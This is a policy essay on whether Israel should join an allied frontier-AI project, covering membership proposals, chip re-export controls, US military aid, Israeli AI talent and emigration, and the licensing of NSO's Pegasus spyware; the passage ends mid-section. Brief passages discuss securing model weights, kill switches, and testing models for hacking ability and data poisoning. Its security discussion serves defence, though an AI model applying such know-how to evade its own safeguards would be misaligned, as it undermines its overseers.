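# Israel as a member of an allied AI project: its AI talent, its technology transfers to China and its military use of AI

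## What an allied AI project would ask of a member, and why Israel is a hard case

An allied AI project is a joint effort by a limited group of friendly states to develop, host or protect the most advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates argue that few countries could pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, on their own, and that the chips, specialists and electricity it needs are spread across several countries friendly to the United States. Israel is one of the harder candidates for membership to decide on. It has a high concentration of AI and cyber specialists, but it also has a history of arms and technology reaching China against American wishes, and its military's use of AI in Gaza has made association with it politically damaging.

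### Three degrees of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on AI to very different degrees. At the least demanding level, they secure supply chains by agreeing to keep minerals, chips and data-centre equipment flowing among themselves and to depend less on China. Pax Silica, a non-binding US-led coalition that began in December 2025 and includes Israel, does this.

An allied project could go further and share chips and research. The US government uses export licences to control which foreign buyers can get the best American AI chips, the processors (also called GPUs) that train and run AI models. It also funds joint research with some partners, including Israel since 1977 through the BIRD Foundation. The foundation funds joint projects between American and Israeli firms, which repay the money only if a product reaches the market. Siskind (2026), an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense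 of Democracies in Washington, counts about 1,200 such projects with more than $10 billion in revenues, and wants Congress to fund a dedicated AI track.

Joint training, in which several states would finance, staff and govern a single frontier model, is the most demanding form of cooperation. No group of states does this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds frontier developers only in the United States and China. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train their own general-purpose models, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers.

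There is no record of how any country behaves inside a joint frontier AI project. Evidence about how Israel would behave as a member has to come from existing frameworks for supply chains and chips, and from older disputes over radar, drones and Chinese investment.

### What published proposals require of members

Two proposals are detailed enough to show what membership would involve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic would build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought bases its plan on Intelsat, the US-led organisation that built a global satellite communications system in the 1960s. Forethought defines AGI (artificial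 general intelligence) as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

Members would first have to contribute money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a 2026 frontier model, and projections of $1–3 billion for the models of late 2027. Belfield, extrapolating from older trends, projects $10–100 billion per training run within a decade, and the cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. Belfield suggests the F-35 fighter programme as a model for dividing the bill. Its partner states sit in three tiers, which reflect how much each state pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for contracts and how early it gets the aircraft. Israel flies the F-35 but is not on Belfield's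 list of partners, so the precedent allows for a customer with no share in the programme.

Forethought would divide ownership instead. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all states that abstain from training their own frontier models, and latecomers could buy the remaining 23%.

Chips and energy matter about as much as cash. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that are essential to making advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this gives them leverage over Washington, because they could withhold supplies from a purely American project or provide them to a rival one. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Belfield expects Britain and Canada to contribute talent and their long experience of sharing intelligence with the United States. A small country with many good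 engineers but no chokepoint in the chip supply chain would also have to make its case on talent. But talent is easier to do without than Dutch lithography machines, and engineers can emigrate.

For security, Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, with the US national security agencies in charge of guards, networks and vetting. Forethought would give Washington less control. It would place half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding states, and give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch. If the technology allows, it would also encrypt the model and split it among the founders, so that nobody could open it without the consent of two thirds of them.

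The last requirement, political legitimacy, is the vaguest. Belfield defines a legitimate project as one that people widely accept as fair and that spreads its benefits broadly, and thinks an allied project would be more legitimate than a purely American one because several elected governments would be accountable for it. Belfield also expects Washington to make the decisions, with the allies consulted and free to leave. Under that arrangement, the project would have to stay acceptable to most of its members. A state whose conduct in war angers voters in the other member countries would make that harder, even if its engineers contributed a lot.

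Israel is on neither list of members. Belfield's allies are liberal democracies in Europe and East Asia, plus Canada and Australia. Forethought's founders are the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. Neither text argues for leaving Israel out, so the omission is limited evidence against its membership. Forethought's draft treaty would let Israel in by default. Any government that accepts the rules may buy equity and join, and keeping out a willing state takes two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But a state that joined this way would not hold a kill switch or any part of the encrypted model.

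The question matters less in more inclusive designs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a treaty body with broad membership, on the grounds that states which would otherwise lose a technology race need a reason to sign. Other plans specifically include Israel but don't propose a frontier model shared among many allies. *U.S.–Israel Tech Alliance* (2026), by the American policy group SCSP and the Israeli policy group MIND Israel, calls for a technology compact between the two countries, citing their complementary strengths and competition with China. Project Spire is a proposed joint AI hub in the Negev desert, but the State Department could not confirm any details when JNS asked about it for *Are Israel and the United States planning a joint AI hub*. According to The Jerusalem Post, the project's supporters credit Israel with speed, technical depth, battlefield innovation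 and trust with Washington, the last of which is the most open to dispute.

### What can leak

A joint project has several things worth stealing, and they can leak in different ways. Model weights are the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND grades protection for weights from SL1 to SL5. In September 2024, Belfield found that no AI company had reached SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes SL4 or SL5.

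Training methods are harder to guard because people can pass them on in conversation. They include the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the fixes for runs that fail. Chip designs are stored in files at the companies that design and make the chips, and a thief who gets the files still needs a factory able to use them. Finished chips can go missing from a warehouse.

Admitting an ally means admitting its people, who carry all of this knowledge home with them. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the American atomic bomb and was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the project. Belfield describes guarding against such spies with the vetting that secret government sites already use, which includes questions about money and private life, limits on foreign travel and sometimes a bar on anyone with close family in a hostile state.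 This vetting slows research and deters recruits. It also does little about a researcher who serves honestly for three years and then joins a start-up whose investors the project knows nothing about.

### Export controls, dual use and re-export

Governments try to stop such leaks with export controls, rules that require a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go abroad. The controls cover weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Dual-use technology is harder to control because the same AI chip can serve a hospital or a missile designer, so the authorities have to judge the buyer as well as the product. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use exports, including AI chips. Under US rules, explaining a controlled process to a foreign engineer can itself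 be an export. In Israel, the Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), part of the defence ministry, licenses military exports.

An export licence covers a particular buyer, but that buyer can later resell the goods. Suppose an American company is licensed to ship a thousand AI chips to a data-centre operator in Israel. Two years later the operator buys newer chips and sells the old ones to a cloud company in China. That sale is a re-export, the transfer of a controlled item from the country that first received it to a third country. American law requires a new licence for it, even though no American takes part. If the operator never applies, the American government may not find out until the chips turn up in China.

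Belfield's remedy is a register in which every advanced chip has an identity number and the last recorded owner is responsible if the chip disappears. Each chip could also reply to a coded signal, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was.

If Israeli engineers design a weapon without controlled American parts or technology, US re-export rules do not apply, so Washington cannot block a sale by refusing a licence and has to object by other means. This was largely the case in its disputes with Israel over the Phalcon radar aircraft and the Harpy drone, both of which concerned China. Frontier AI could widen this gap in the rules, since an engineer who has learned a training method can apply it at home without any American parts.

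### Israel's security ties to the United States

Washington's other means come mostly from its close defence relationship with Israel, which is less formal than outsiders tend to assume. Since 1999 the relationship has been based on ten-year memorandums of understanding about military aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* describes the first as a political commitment, and Congress still has to approve the money. That agreement provided at least $21.3 billion in military aid and the next one $30 billion. The current memorandum covers the fiscal years 2019 to 2028 and promises $38 billion, or $3.8 billion a year, with $33 billion of the total for weapons and training and $5 billion for missile defence. Israel could once spend part of the grant at home, but the current agreement phases out that right, as Dana Stroul explains in the Washington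 Institute's *Graduating Israel from U.S. Military Aid* (2026), so more of the money goes to American manufacturers.

Whether the aid will last until 2028 became uncertain in November 2026. President Trump said on election day that he and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had agreed to end it by the end of the year. ABC News' *Trump says US will end military aid to Israel* (2026) noted that he did not specify which forms of aid would stop, or how. Six days later the Israeli news site Ynet reported talks on a new agreement that would run to 2033 and then phase the aid out. According to DeCamp's *US, Israel in Talks To Extend Military Aid Through 2033* (2026), published by the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, the weapons grant would stay at $3.3 billion a year, but the term would be half as long. i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026) described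 the same report as a halving of the aid itself. The two versions may differ only because five years at the old rate would come to about half the old total.

For an AI project, the amount of American aid to Israel matters less than the leverage it gives Washington. Cook (2026) observes in *Donald Trump announces end to Israel payments as Americans head to polls* that ending the aid could reduce American control over future Israeli military operations. It would presumably also reduce American control over Israeli exports. Netanyahu wants to replace the aid with closer integration of the two countries' arms industries, and DeCamp reports that both the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence bill contain provisions for this. Integration would give Washington a different kind of leverage, because Israeli firms that build weapons with American partners would have contracts to lose, but it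 would also expose more shared technology to leaks.

The United States and Israel already do a good deal of joint weapons work. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.–Israel Security and Defense Cooperation in the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists cooperation on three missile defence systems (Iron Dome, David's Sling and Arrow 3), programmes to counter tunnels and drones, and production of some of the equipment in the United States.

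The United States and Israel have no mutual defence treaty. *From Partner to Ally*, by the advocacy group JINSA, counts 52 allies that the United States has promised to defend, none of them in the Middle East. Israel is a major non-NATO ally, a lesser status that brings military and financial privileges but no promise of defence. Washington has held back from a formal treaty, and *A US Israeli Defense Treaty* (2024), from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that Israel's own defence establishment has long opposed one.

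All eight states that Forethought would make founders alongside the United States have a defence treaty with it, either directly or through NATO. Belfield's list has one conspicuous exception, Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with Washington but makes most of the world's advanced chips. A country can evidently do without the treaty if it has something the project cannot get elsewhere. Much of the argument over admitting Israel is about whether its talent is scarce enough to earn the same exception.

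### Five questions for comparing the cases

The rest of the argument turns on conduct, and the same five questions apply to each episode in Israel's record.

Each case raises five questions. The first is what Israel offered or transferred, because a finished weapon, a port contract and an engineer's know-how need different safeguards. The second is who decided. It may have been a prime minister, a licensing office or a private company, and a promise from the Israeli government binds only the people it controls. The third is how Washington found out. If Israel disclosed the matter itself, that is evidence of its reliability as a partner, while a discovery by American intelligence suggests that other transfers may have gone unnoticed. The fourth is what leverage Washington used, and whether it would still have that leverage if military aid ended. The fifth is whether Israel then cancelled one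 deal or passed a law and built an agency that could stop the next one.

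## Israel's AI researchers and companies: how many, how good and how likely to stay

Israel's case for membership depends mainly on its AI talent. The most detailed account of that talent is the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the government agency that funds Israeli technology companies. The agency's job is to promote the industry, so its praise needs checking, but much of the document is about what Israel lacks.

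### What the talent ranking measures

According to the Innovation Authority, Israel has the highest concentration of AI talent in the world. The ranking comes from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, which takes the data from LinkedIn. It measures the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills on their profiles or hold an AI job. Israel's share for 2024 was about 2%, the highest of the countries compared.

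LinkedIn members describe their own skills and have a reason to add fashionable ones. The figure is also a share of LinkedIn members, not of all workers, so it will be higher in a country where only office workers have profiles than in one where other workers have them too. On the other hand, engineers in Israeli military intelligence and the defence industry may leave their work off LinkedIn, which would make the figure too low. The figure also does not measure ability. A joint project would want people who can plan the training of a frontier model, but LinkedIn counts them together with engineers who add a finished model to a shopping site.

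Israel has a high concentration of AI talent among its LinkedIn members, but the Innovation Authority concedes that the country's pool is small in absolute terms. It also says that other countries may erode Israel's lead because they are spending heavily on training and recruitment. A survey that it ran with the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research centre in Haifa, found that Israel was about 2,400 experts short of what it needs to build leading companies in AI applications.

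### Research and companies

Other scientists cite Israeli AI research heavily. The Innovation Authority, again using Stanford's index, puts its citation impact at 6.2 times the world average and ranks Israel first in AI patents per person. In a report summarised in Ynetnews' *New report on AI in Israel highlights strengths, challenges*, Israel's science ministry ranks the country first in the world for citations per AI paper. The ministry also found that Israeli researchers had contributed to about 4% of the world's significant machine-learning systems, more than 30 times Israel's share of the world's population.

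However, a few very widely cited papers can raise a small country's average, and "contributed to" may cover a single Israeli co-author on a system that an American company built and owns. The 4% is large for Israel's population, but it also means that about 96% of significant systems had no Israeli contributor. The ministry also reported a 28% decline in Israeli publications in AI-related fields compared with OECD countries, and slowing growth in the number of AI specialists.

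Estimates of the number of companies are fairly close. Ynetnews gives the ministry's figure of 2,132 active AI start-ups, and the Innovation Authority counts 2,350 AI companies, up from 1,250 when the government began its first AI programme in 2021. Estimates of the money they have raised vary much more. The ministry's total is about $78 billion, while the Authority gives roughly $30 billion of venture capital in one place and, in another, more than $15 billion over a decade for the leading AI start-ups. The differences presumably come from what counts as an AI company, since a cybersecurity firm that uses machine learning to sort alerts could be included or left out.

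Stanford's figures for 2013 to 2024, which the Authority reproduces, are more useful because they apply one definition to every country. Excluding the United States and China, Israel ranked second to Britain in AI start-ups founded and third, behind Britain and Canada, in private AI investment. These rankings are not adjusted for population, which makes them remarkable for a country of about ten million people. They show that Israelis are very good at starting AI companies, though that is a different skill from training frontier models.

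Israel ranks lower in indexes that give weight to computing power and infrastructure. In the Tortoise Global AI Index, which combines absolute and per-person measures, it fell from fifth place in 2021 to ninth in 2024, then rose to seventh in 2025. The Innovation Authority links the fall to the race to build large language models, in which Israel's per-person advantages could not make up for the size of the American and Chinese economies.

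### Who employs them

Foreign companies run more than 400 research and development centres in Israel and employ tens of thousands of engineers there. Nvidia's are the most important for AI. According to the Innovation Authority, Nvidia employs 5,000 people at seven Israeli sites, its largest development operation outside the United States, and plans to double that workforce with a new campus in Kiryat Tivon, in northern Israel.

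Part of Nvidia's Israeli operation comes from Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought for $6.9 billion. Mellanox developed the InfiniBand technology that connects AI chips in data centres. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Israeli engineers therefore already contribute to frontier AI, but as employees of an American company. The Authority complains that researchers at foreign companies work on their parent companies' problems and not on Israel's priorities.

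Israeli companies are strongest at putting AI into products. The Innovation Authority counts 123 companies in what it calls physical AI, meaning systems that sense and act in the physical world. Together they have more than $12 billion of venture capital. About half work on computer vision, including Mobileye, whose driver-assistance technology is in more than 230 million vehicles. Others design chips for running AI inside a device, or build storage and cooling for data centres.

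Two companies come closer to frontier work. AI21 Labs, founded by three Israeli entrepreneurs in 2017, has trained its own general-purpose language models, though with far less computing power than the leading American companies use. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, operates partly in Israel and has reached a valuation of $32 billion. The Innovation Authority cites it as evidence that a frontier company can work in Israel.

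University AI research is concentrated in a few places. Tel Aviv University and the Technion were the most active in AI over the past decade, according to Ynetnews. The Hebrew University and the Weizmann Institute also have strong groups. The Innovation Authority finds that the universities work separately and that AI developed in defence laboratories rarely reaches civilian researchers in any organised way.

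Israel's AI sector depends heavily on foreign money. Ynetnews' *High-tech brain drain grows as thousands of developers leave Israel* reports that 47% of the funding for business research in Israel comes from abroad, compared with an OECD average of 9%. The Israeli government can encourage AI companies but does not direct most of them, and foreign owners can leave. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in September 2026 that Intel was shutting down its AI lab in Israel.

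### How much of the work is on frontier models

The Israel Innovation Authority writes that Israel "does not have, and will not have, a competitive advantage" in the race to build AGI, because it lacks the computing power, the capital and the companies. It expects any breakthrough to come from Silicon Valley or China, and advises Israel to turn the result into products. It also finds that the big foreign research centres in Israel do less work than they could on core models, safety research and new model designs.

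The same document notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet opened operations in Israel, and proposes that the government try to attract them. It argues that even a small research team would expose local engineers to frontier work, and that some of them would later start their own companies. Both companies have since entered Israel, but only to sell their products. Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI hired two senior executives, who answer to its British division, to promote its products, and that Anthropic entered the market through three Israeli partner firms. i24NEWS's *OpenAI expands to Israel* (2026) had already remarked in the summer, when the first plans for OpenAI's arrival came out, that the company was pursuing customers without setting up research.

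Frontier companies do most of their research at home, so their absence from Israel doesn't imply a low opinion of its engineers. The great majority of Anthropic's developers work in San Francisco, according to Globes' *Anthropic expanding Israel marketing and sales* (2026). The company also has offices in Paris, Munich, Tokyo and elsewhere, but London is the only one outside the United States where the article mentions a technical team. The effect on an allied project is the same whatever the reason, because few people in Israel can have learned to train a frontier model by doing it there.

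### Where new specialists come from

Most Israeli technology jobs do not require an advanced degree, but companies that develop AI models need people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, mathematics and related fields, which take years to earn. About two thirds of technology workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the United States. Israel has had no comparable immigration since the 1990s, when people came from the former Soviet Union, so it depends almost entirely on people trained in its own universities and army.

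The Israeli army's technology units, above all the signals-intelligence unit 8200, trained many founders of the country's cybersecurity companies. The Innovation Authority finds that the military has not yet become a significant source of AI specialists. One likely reason is that recruits are young. A gifted nineteen-year-old can learn to break into networks during military service, but people usually start researching new AI models after a doctorate.

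That puts the burden on the universities, where the Innovation Authority sees the main bottleneck. They don't have enough AI lecturers, partly because companies offer leading researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars. The shortage also perpetuates itself, because departments with few lecturers can supervise few of the doctoral students who would become lecturers. Fewer young Israelis also want to study computer science, which the Authority attributes to about three years without net growth in programming jobs and to fear that AI agents will replace programmers. Demand for electrical engineering has risen instead.

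It proposes retraining physicists, mathematicians and experienced software engineers, which could produce results fairly soon. It also proposes recruiting abroad with a special AI visa. Recruits would include foreign experts, Israelis at universities overseas, and people entitled to immigrate under the Law of Return, which gives Jews and their close relatives the right to settle in Israel. Training enough new researchers at home will take several more years.

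### The fall in research and development jobs

In 2025 the number of research and development employees in Israeli high-tech fell for the first time in at least a decade. The Innovation Authority's yearly report on the industry put the loss at about 3,500 people. Ynetnews reports that high-tech employed about 400,000 people, 49% of them in research and development, so the loss was less than 2% of these jobs. The industry as a whole grew by 2.5%. The Aaron Institute, an economics research centre at Reichman University, uses a wider definition of high-tech, with 570,000 workers, and found a decline of 1.1%.

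In Calcalist's *The great high-tech shift*, Dror Bin, the outgoing head of the Innovation Authority, blames AI, arguing that it lets companies produce more with the same number of developers and lets product managers do work that once needed a programmer. The breakdown by sector gives this some support. Software companies cut their research and development staff by 3.5%, while hardware companies increased theirs by 11.9%, and about 15,000 people took product jobs across the industry. If engineers had only been fleeing the war, hardware teams should have shrunk too. But Bin also attributes the growth in hardware partly to defence technology, so the war may have created enough new jobs there to hide any losses.

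Sergei Sumkin, who wrote the Aaron Institute's report, thinks it is too early to name a cause, according to Ynetnews' *Israel's high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*. Sumkin does not expect AI to reduce employment. The institute suggests that Israeli companies are maturing, and that a company with a finished product and many customers needs relatively more product managers. This fits the growth in product jobs about as well as Bin's theory does, but neither Bin nor the institute has data on why particular companies cut particular jobs.

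Companies are also moving work abroad. According to Calcalist, private Israeli technology companies had 69% of their employees in Israel in January 2019 and 62% in March 2026. Most of the growth abroad was in the United States, and it included research and development as well as sales. Some of this growth is normal for any successful company from a small country, and Bin traces part of it to the pandemic. The war then gave companies more reasons to expand abroad, as employees left for long periods of reserve duty, flights became scarce, and managers wanted a second team in a safer place.

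Israeli start-ups used to send salespeople abroad and keep their developers in Israel. The Aaron Institute found that some now hire Israeli developers who already live in the United States or Portugal, which is more worrying for Israel. Artemis, a cybersecurity company that recently raised $70 million, has Israeli founders and many Israeli employees but no development centre in Israel.

### Emigration since 2023

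The best recent figures on emigration come from Tel Aviv University's *Emigration from Israel Remains at Record Levels, New TAU Study Finds* (2026). Three economists used official records to count Israelis who left the country for at least three consecutive months. The number rose 47%, from 183,219 in 2013–2015 to 268,509 in 2023–2025. Israel's population grew by about 20% between the two periods, so the increase per person was closer to 20%.

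The three-month count includes people who went travelling or studied abroad for a term. The economists used it because the usual measure, a year abroad, will not be available for 2025 until early 2027. The two measures have moved closely together in the past, so the economists used the relationship between them to estimate that between 45,000 and 50,000 of the people who left in 2025 will stay away for a year or more. Their earlier work found that departures had risen among engineers, doctors and people with PhDs. They do not think current levels threaten the economy, but they worry that further shocks could start a spiral in which departures encourage more departures.

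The war that began in October 2023 cannot fully explain the departures, because the economists date the wave from the beginning of that year, when the government was pushing a plan to weaken the courts amid large protests. Departures reached 86,509 in 2023 and rose only to 91,499 in 2024, the first full year of war. Politics and war probably both matter, but the statistics don't record why people left, and many had more than one reason.

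Fewer technology workers have left than these totals might suggest. Calcalist cites official data showing that long-term departures of high-tech employees rose 14% in the summer of 2024, with some easing in 2025. In a survey by the Innovation Authority and the consulting firm Zviran at the end of 2025, 35% of technology companies reported more requests from employees to move abroad, but only 19% had sent more people.

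Academics matter most for frontier research, and since 2023 more of them have left Israel than have returned. Ynetnews' *Brain drain deepens as more Israeli academics leave and fewer return* reports that, according to official figures for 2024, 11.9% of Israelis with PhDs had lived abroad for at least three years. The heads of the research universities put the share at about a quarter for PhDs in mathematics and computer science. These figures cover people who graduated between 1990 and 2018, so many of them must have left long before the war or the judicial plan. Israel has been losing computer scientists for decades, and recent events have increased the losses.

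### The government's programme

Israel's first national AI programme began in November 2021 with a budget of about one billion shekels, or roughly $290 million at the average 2025 exchange rate. It paid for scholarships, retraining and access to public data. The whole budget would have covered about one training run of a 2026 frontier model.

The most visible result is a national supercomputer with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which the cloud company Nebius built and operates. Total investment exceeded half a billion shekels, of which 150 million came from the programme. Start-ups and universities can use about a quarter of the chips at a subsidised price. Running all 4,000 chips for a year would give about 35 million chip-hours, worth roughly $120 million at $3.50 an hour, the price the Innovation Authority uses in its own estimates. Even a full year of the whole machine's time would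 provide less computing than one frontier training run needs. The supercomputer is useful for teaching students and training smaller models, but it would add very little to an allied project.

The government has since given AI more political weight. By April 2026 it had created a National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office to coordinate the ministries' work. On 16 June the cabinet approved a new national programme that aims to make Israel one of the world's leading countries in AI, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). Netanyahu and the Directorate's head, the reserve brigadier general Erez Askal, launched the programme in August. Netanyahu promised that Israel would become a global superpower, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower*,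 whereas the Innovation Authority had advised against competing with the great powers on scale.

The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* questioned whether the plan had the budget and infrastructure it needed. In November the government announced a National AI Institute under the Directorate, according to the Russian-language NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле создан Национальный институт искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Innovation Authority had argued in April for an institute where university, defence and company researchers could work together. Such an institute could help Israel keep researchers who now go abroad, but it will need several years and a steady budget before anyone can tell whether it does.

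### What Israel's engineers could add to a joint project

American companies can already get Israeli talent without any agreement between governments. Decart, a start-up founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, has about 100 employees in Israel and develops software that gets more work out of each AI chip. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic signed a letter of intent to buy it for $6 billion, but the deal collapsed in September. Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026) gives two explanations. Bloomberg suggested Anthropic may have found the technology less impressive than it first seemed, or decided it could build something similar itself. People close to Decart said Anthropic liked the technology but wanted the team in California, and the founders refused to leave Tel Aviv.

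Two months later Amazon bought Decart's technology and hired its founders and researchers. The companies did not disclose the price, but Israeli media estimated it at $7.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026). Amazon wants the software for Trainium, its own AI chip, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026). Amazon's chip designers work at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015. Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, attributed the sale to the scale that Amazon can offer (Dina, *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, 2026).

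Suppose a joint project admits Israel and wants to recruit 500 experienced AI engineers there, about five times Decart's Israeli staff or a tenth of Nvidia's. If they come from Nvidia or Amazon, the project's own suppliers lose them, and the allies as a group are no better off unless the project has more important work for them. If they come from Israeli start-ups, the national shortage grows from 2,400 experts to 2,900. Taking them from universities would be worse, because each lecturer who leaves would have trained others. American employers can hire Israelis who have already moved to California whether or not Israel is a member.

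Israeli membership would be most likely to bring the project new talent from the army and the defence laboratories. American companies cannot simply recruit a serving officer or buy a government research group, but the Israeli government could lend such people to a project it had joined. They would have more experience of running AI on drones and sensors in difficult conditions than of training large models, so they would be most useful for security and for military applications. However, voters in other member countries might object to their previous work.

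The value of Israel's membership depends on where frontier AI research takes place. As long as private companies do the research, they can hire Israelis individually, so Israel's talent gives Washington little reason to offer the country membership. If the research moved to secure government sites, as Belfield proposes, Israeli engineers could lose access to work they do today, because American security clearances normally go only to US citizens. The project would then need an agreement with Israel's government to keep them.

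## Israeli cyber expertise and the spyware case

Few Israelis have trained a frontier model, but many know how to break into computer networks and how to keep others out. An allied AI project would need both skills, but it would also have to consider how some Israeli companies have used them. In 2021 the United States put two of these companies on a trade blacklist for selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials.

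### What cyber specialists would do for an AI project

The most obvious task is protecting model weights. A copy of a frontier model fits on ordinary storage drives, and while the model is running, its weights sit in data centres that staff and customers reach over networks. A thief could get in through an unpatched software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier's update. Companies therefore pay specialists to attack their systems and report what worked. Keeping out a state's hackers requires people who know how those hackers operate, and most learned this in an intelligence service.

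Specialists would also test new models for dangerous hacking ability. A tester builds a copy of a company network, gives the model some tools and watches how far it gets without help. If the model fails, the tester must judge whether it lacked the ability or only needed better tools, which is difficult for anyone who could not carry out the attack personally. The US government already needs such people. It has begun a voluntary review scheme that gives it 30 days to assess new models before their release, according to *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), Siskind's policy brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

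The project would have to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks as well. AI agents can search software for flaws and write code to exploit them, which leaves defenders less time to install patches. Attackers also use AI to deceive people. FDD reports that in the year to June 2026 Iran spread hundreds of deepfakes on social media to influence opinion about the war. A thief could use the same technology to imitate a manager's voice and ask an engineer for a password.

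### From conscription to company

Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at 18. The army starts assessing them while they are still at school and gives its intelligence units an early choice of the best candidates. Unit 8200, which intercepts and decodes communications, looks for teenagers who learn fast and work well in teams, and many arrive with little technical training. They take an intensive course and then work on real operations for the rest of their service, which usually lasts two to three years in total. A twenty-year-old there may be responsible for breaking into a foreign network, work that no civilian employer could legally offer.

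After their service, many of them join technology companies or start their own, often with people from the same unit. They already know which of their colleagues are good, and investors treat service in the unit as a recommendation. How much of their later success comes from the training is hard to say, because the unit selects people who would probably have done well anyway. The system also misses a large part of the population, since most Arab citizens and ultra-Orthodox men do not serve.

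Wiz, a cloud security company, is the best-known product of this system. Its founders met in military intelligence, sold their first company to Microsoft in 2015 and started Wiz in 2020. Its software scans customers' cloud accounts for mistakes that would let intruders in, such as a database left open to the internet. The founders rejected Google's first offer and later accepted $32 billion, about $9 billion more, as Fortune's *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025) reported. The sale closed on 11 March 2026. Competition authorities in places including the United States, the European Union, Israel and Saudi Arabia had cleared it without conditions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from Google's law firm on the deal.

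According to the Israel Innovation Authority, it was the largest deal in the history of Israeli high-tech and made up 39% of the sector's $82 billion in mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Another large Israeli security company, CyberArk, agreed that year to sell itself to the American firm Palo Alto Networks for about $25 billion. By comparison, venture capital investment in all of Israeli high-tech came to $15.6 billion.

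These prices show how much companies will pay for cloud security, not whether Israeli firms could protect a frontier model. Wiz mostly finds mistakes in business systems. Protecting model weights from a determined state also requires secure hardware and checks on staff. Wiz is also based in New York and now belongs to Google, so an allied project could buy its software without admitting Israel. The Innovation Authority wants more Israeli companies to become essential suppliers to AI data centres, with security as one of their products. Its five-year target is 15 AI infrastructure companies with annual revenues of $50 million each.

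### What the AI Directorate offered Washington

Israel's National AI Directorate presented its strategy at the Israeli embassy in Washington in June 2026, during a summit of the Pax Silica coalition. The Directorate's head, Erez Askal, used to command Unit 9900, which analyses satellite images and other visual intelligence. Askal described two lines of cyber work: making sure AI models are safe to use ("security for AI") and using AI to defend networks ("AI for cyber"). The Directorate also plans a dedicated effort to detect and counter deepfakes.

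FDD, which attended the event, argues that this is the help Washington needs for its new reviews, because a 30-day window is useful only if the reviewers can recognise what makes a model dangerous. It says a partner that studies how attackers manipulate models or poison their training data could supply some of that knowledge. FDD also urges Congress to pass two amendments to the annual defence bill. One would authorise the US Defense Department to conduct joint research with Israel on AI and quantum technology, and the other would have the State Department set up a US–Israel AI centre in the United States.

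FDD favours closer ties between the two countries. Its brief describes plans and gives no staff numbers or test results for the Directorate, which was only a few months old. Britain could also do this work, since its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models for hacking ability.

### How Israel licensed Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner touching anything, and the operator can then read messages and switch on the microphone. Israeli law treats Pegasus as a defence export, so NSO needs a defence ministry licence to sell it abroad. The Algemeiner's *Israel Eases Rules on Cyber Weapons Exports Despite Criticism* cites NSO's statement that Israel's government approves all the company's sales. It also reports that David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression,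 called the Israeli controls secretive and wanted a human rights review before every sale.

Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, and NSO then cancelled its Saudi contracts. Bergman and Mazzetti (2021) of the New York Times found that the Israeli government had secretly authorised a group of surveillance companies to work for the kingdom, even after the killing. According to Israel National News's summary of their report, officials encouraged NSO and two other firms to continue and licensed a fourth. Candiru, a smaller Israeli spyware company, was one of the firms licensed to work for Saudi Arabia.

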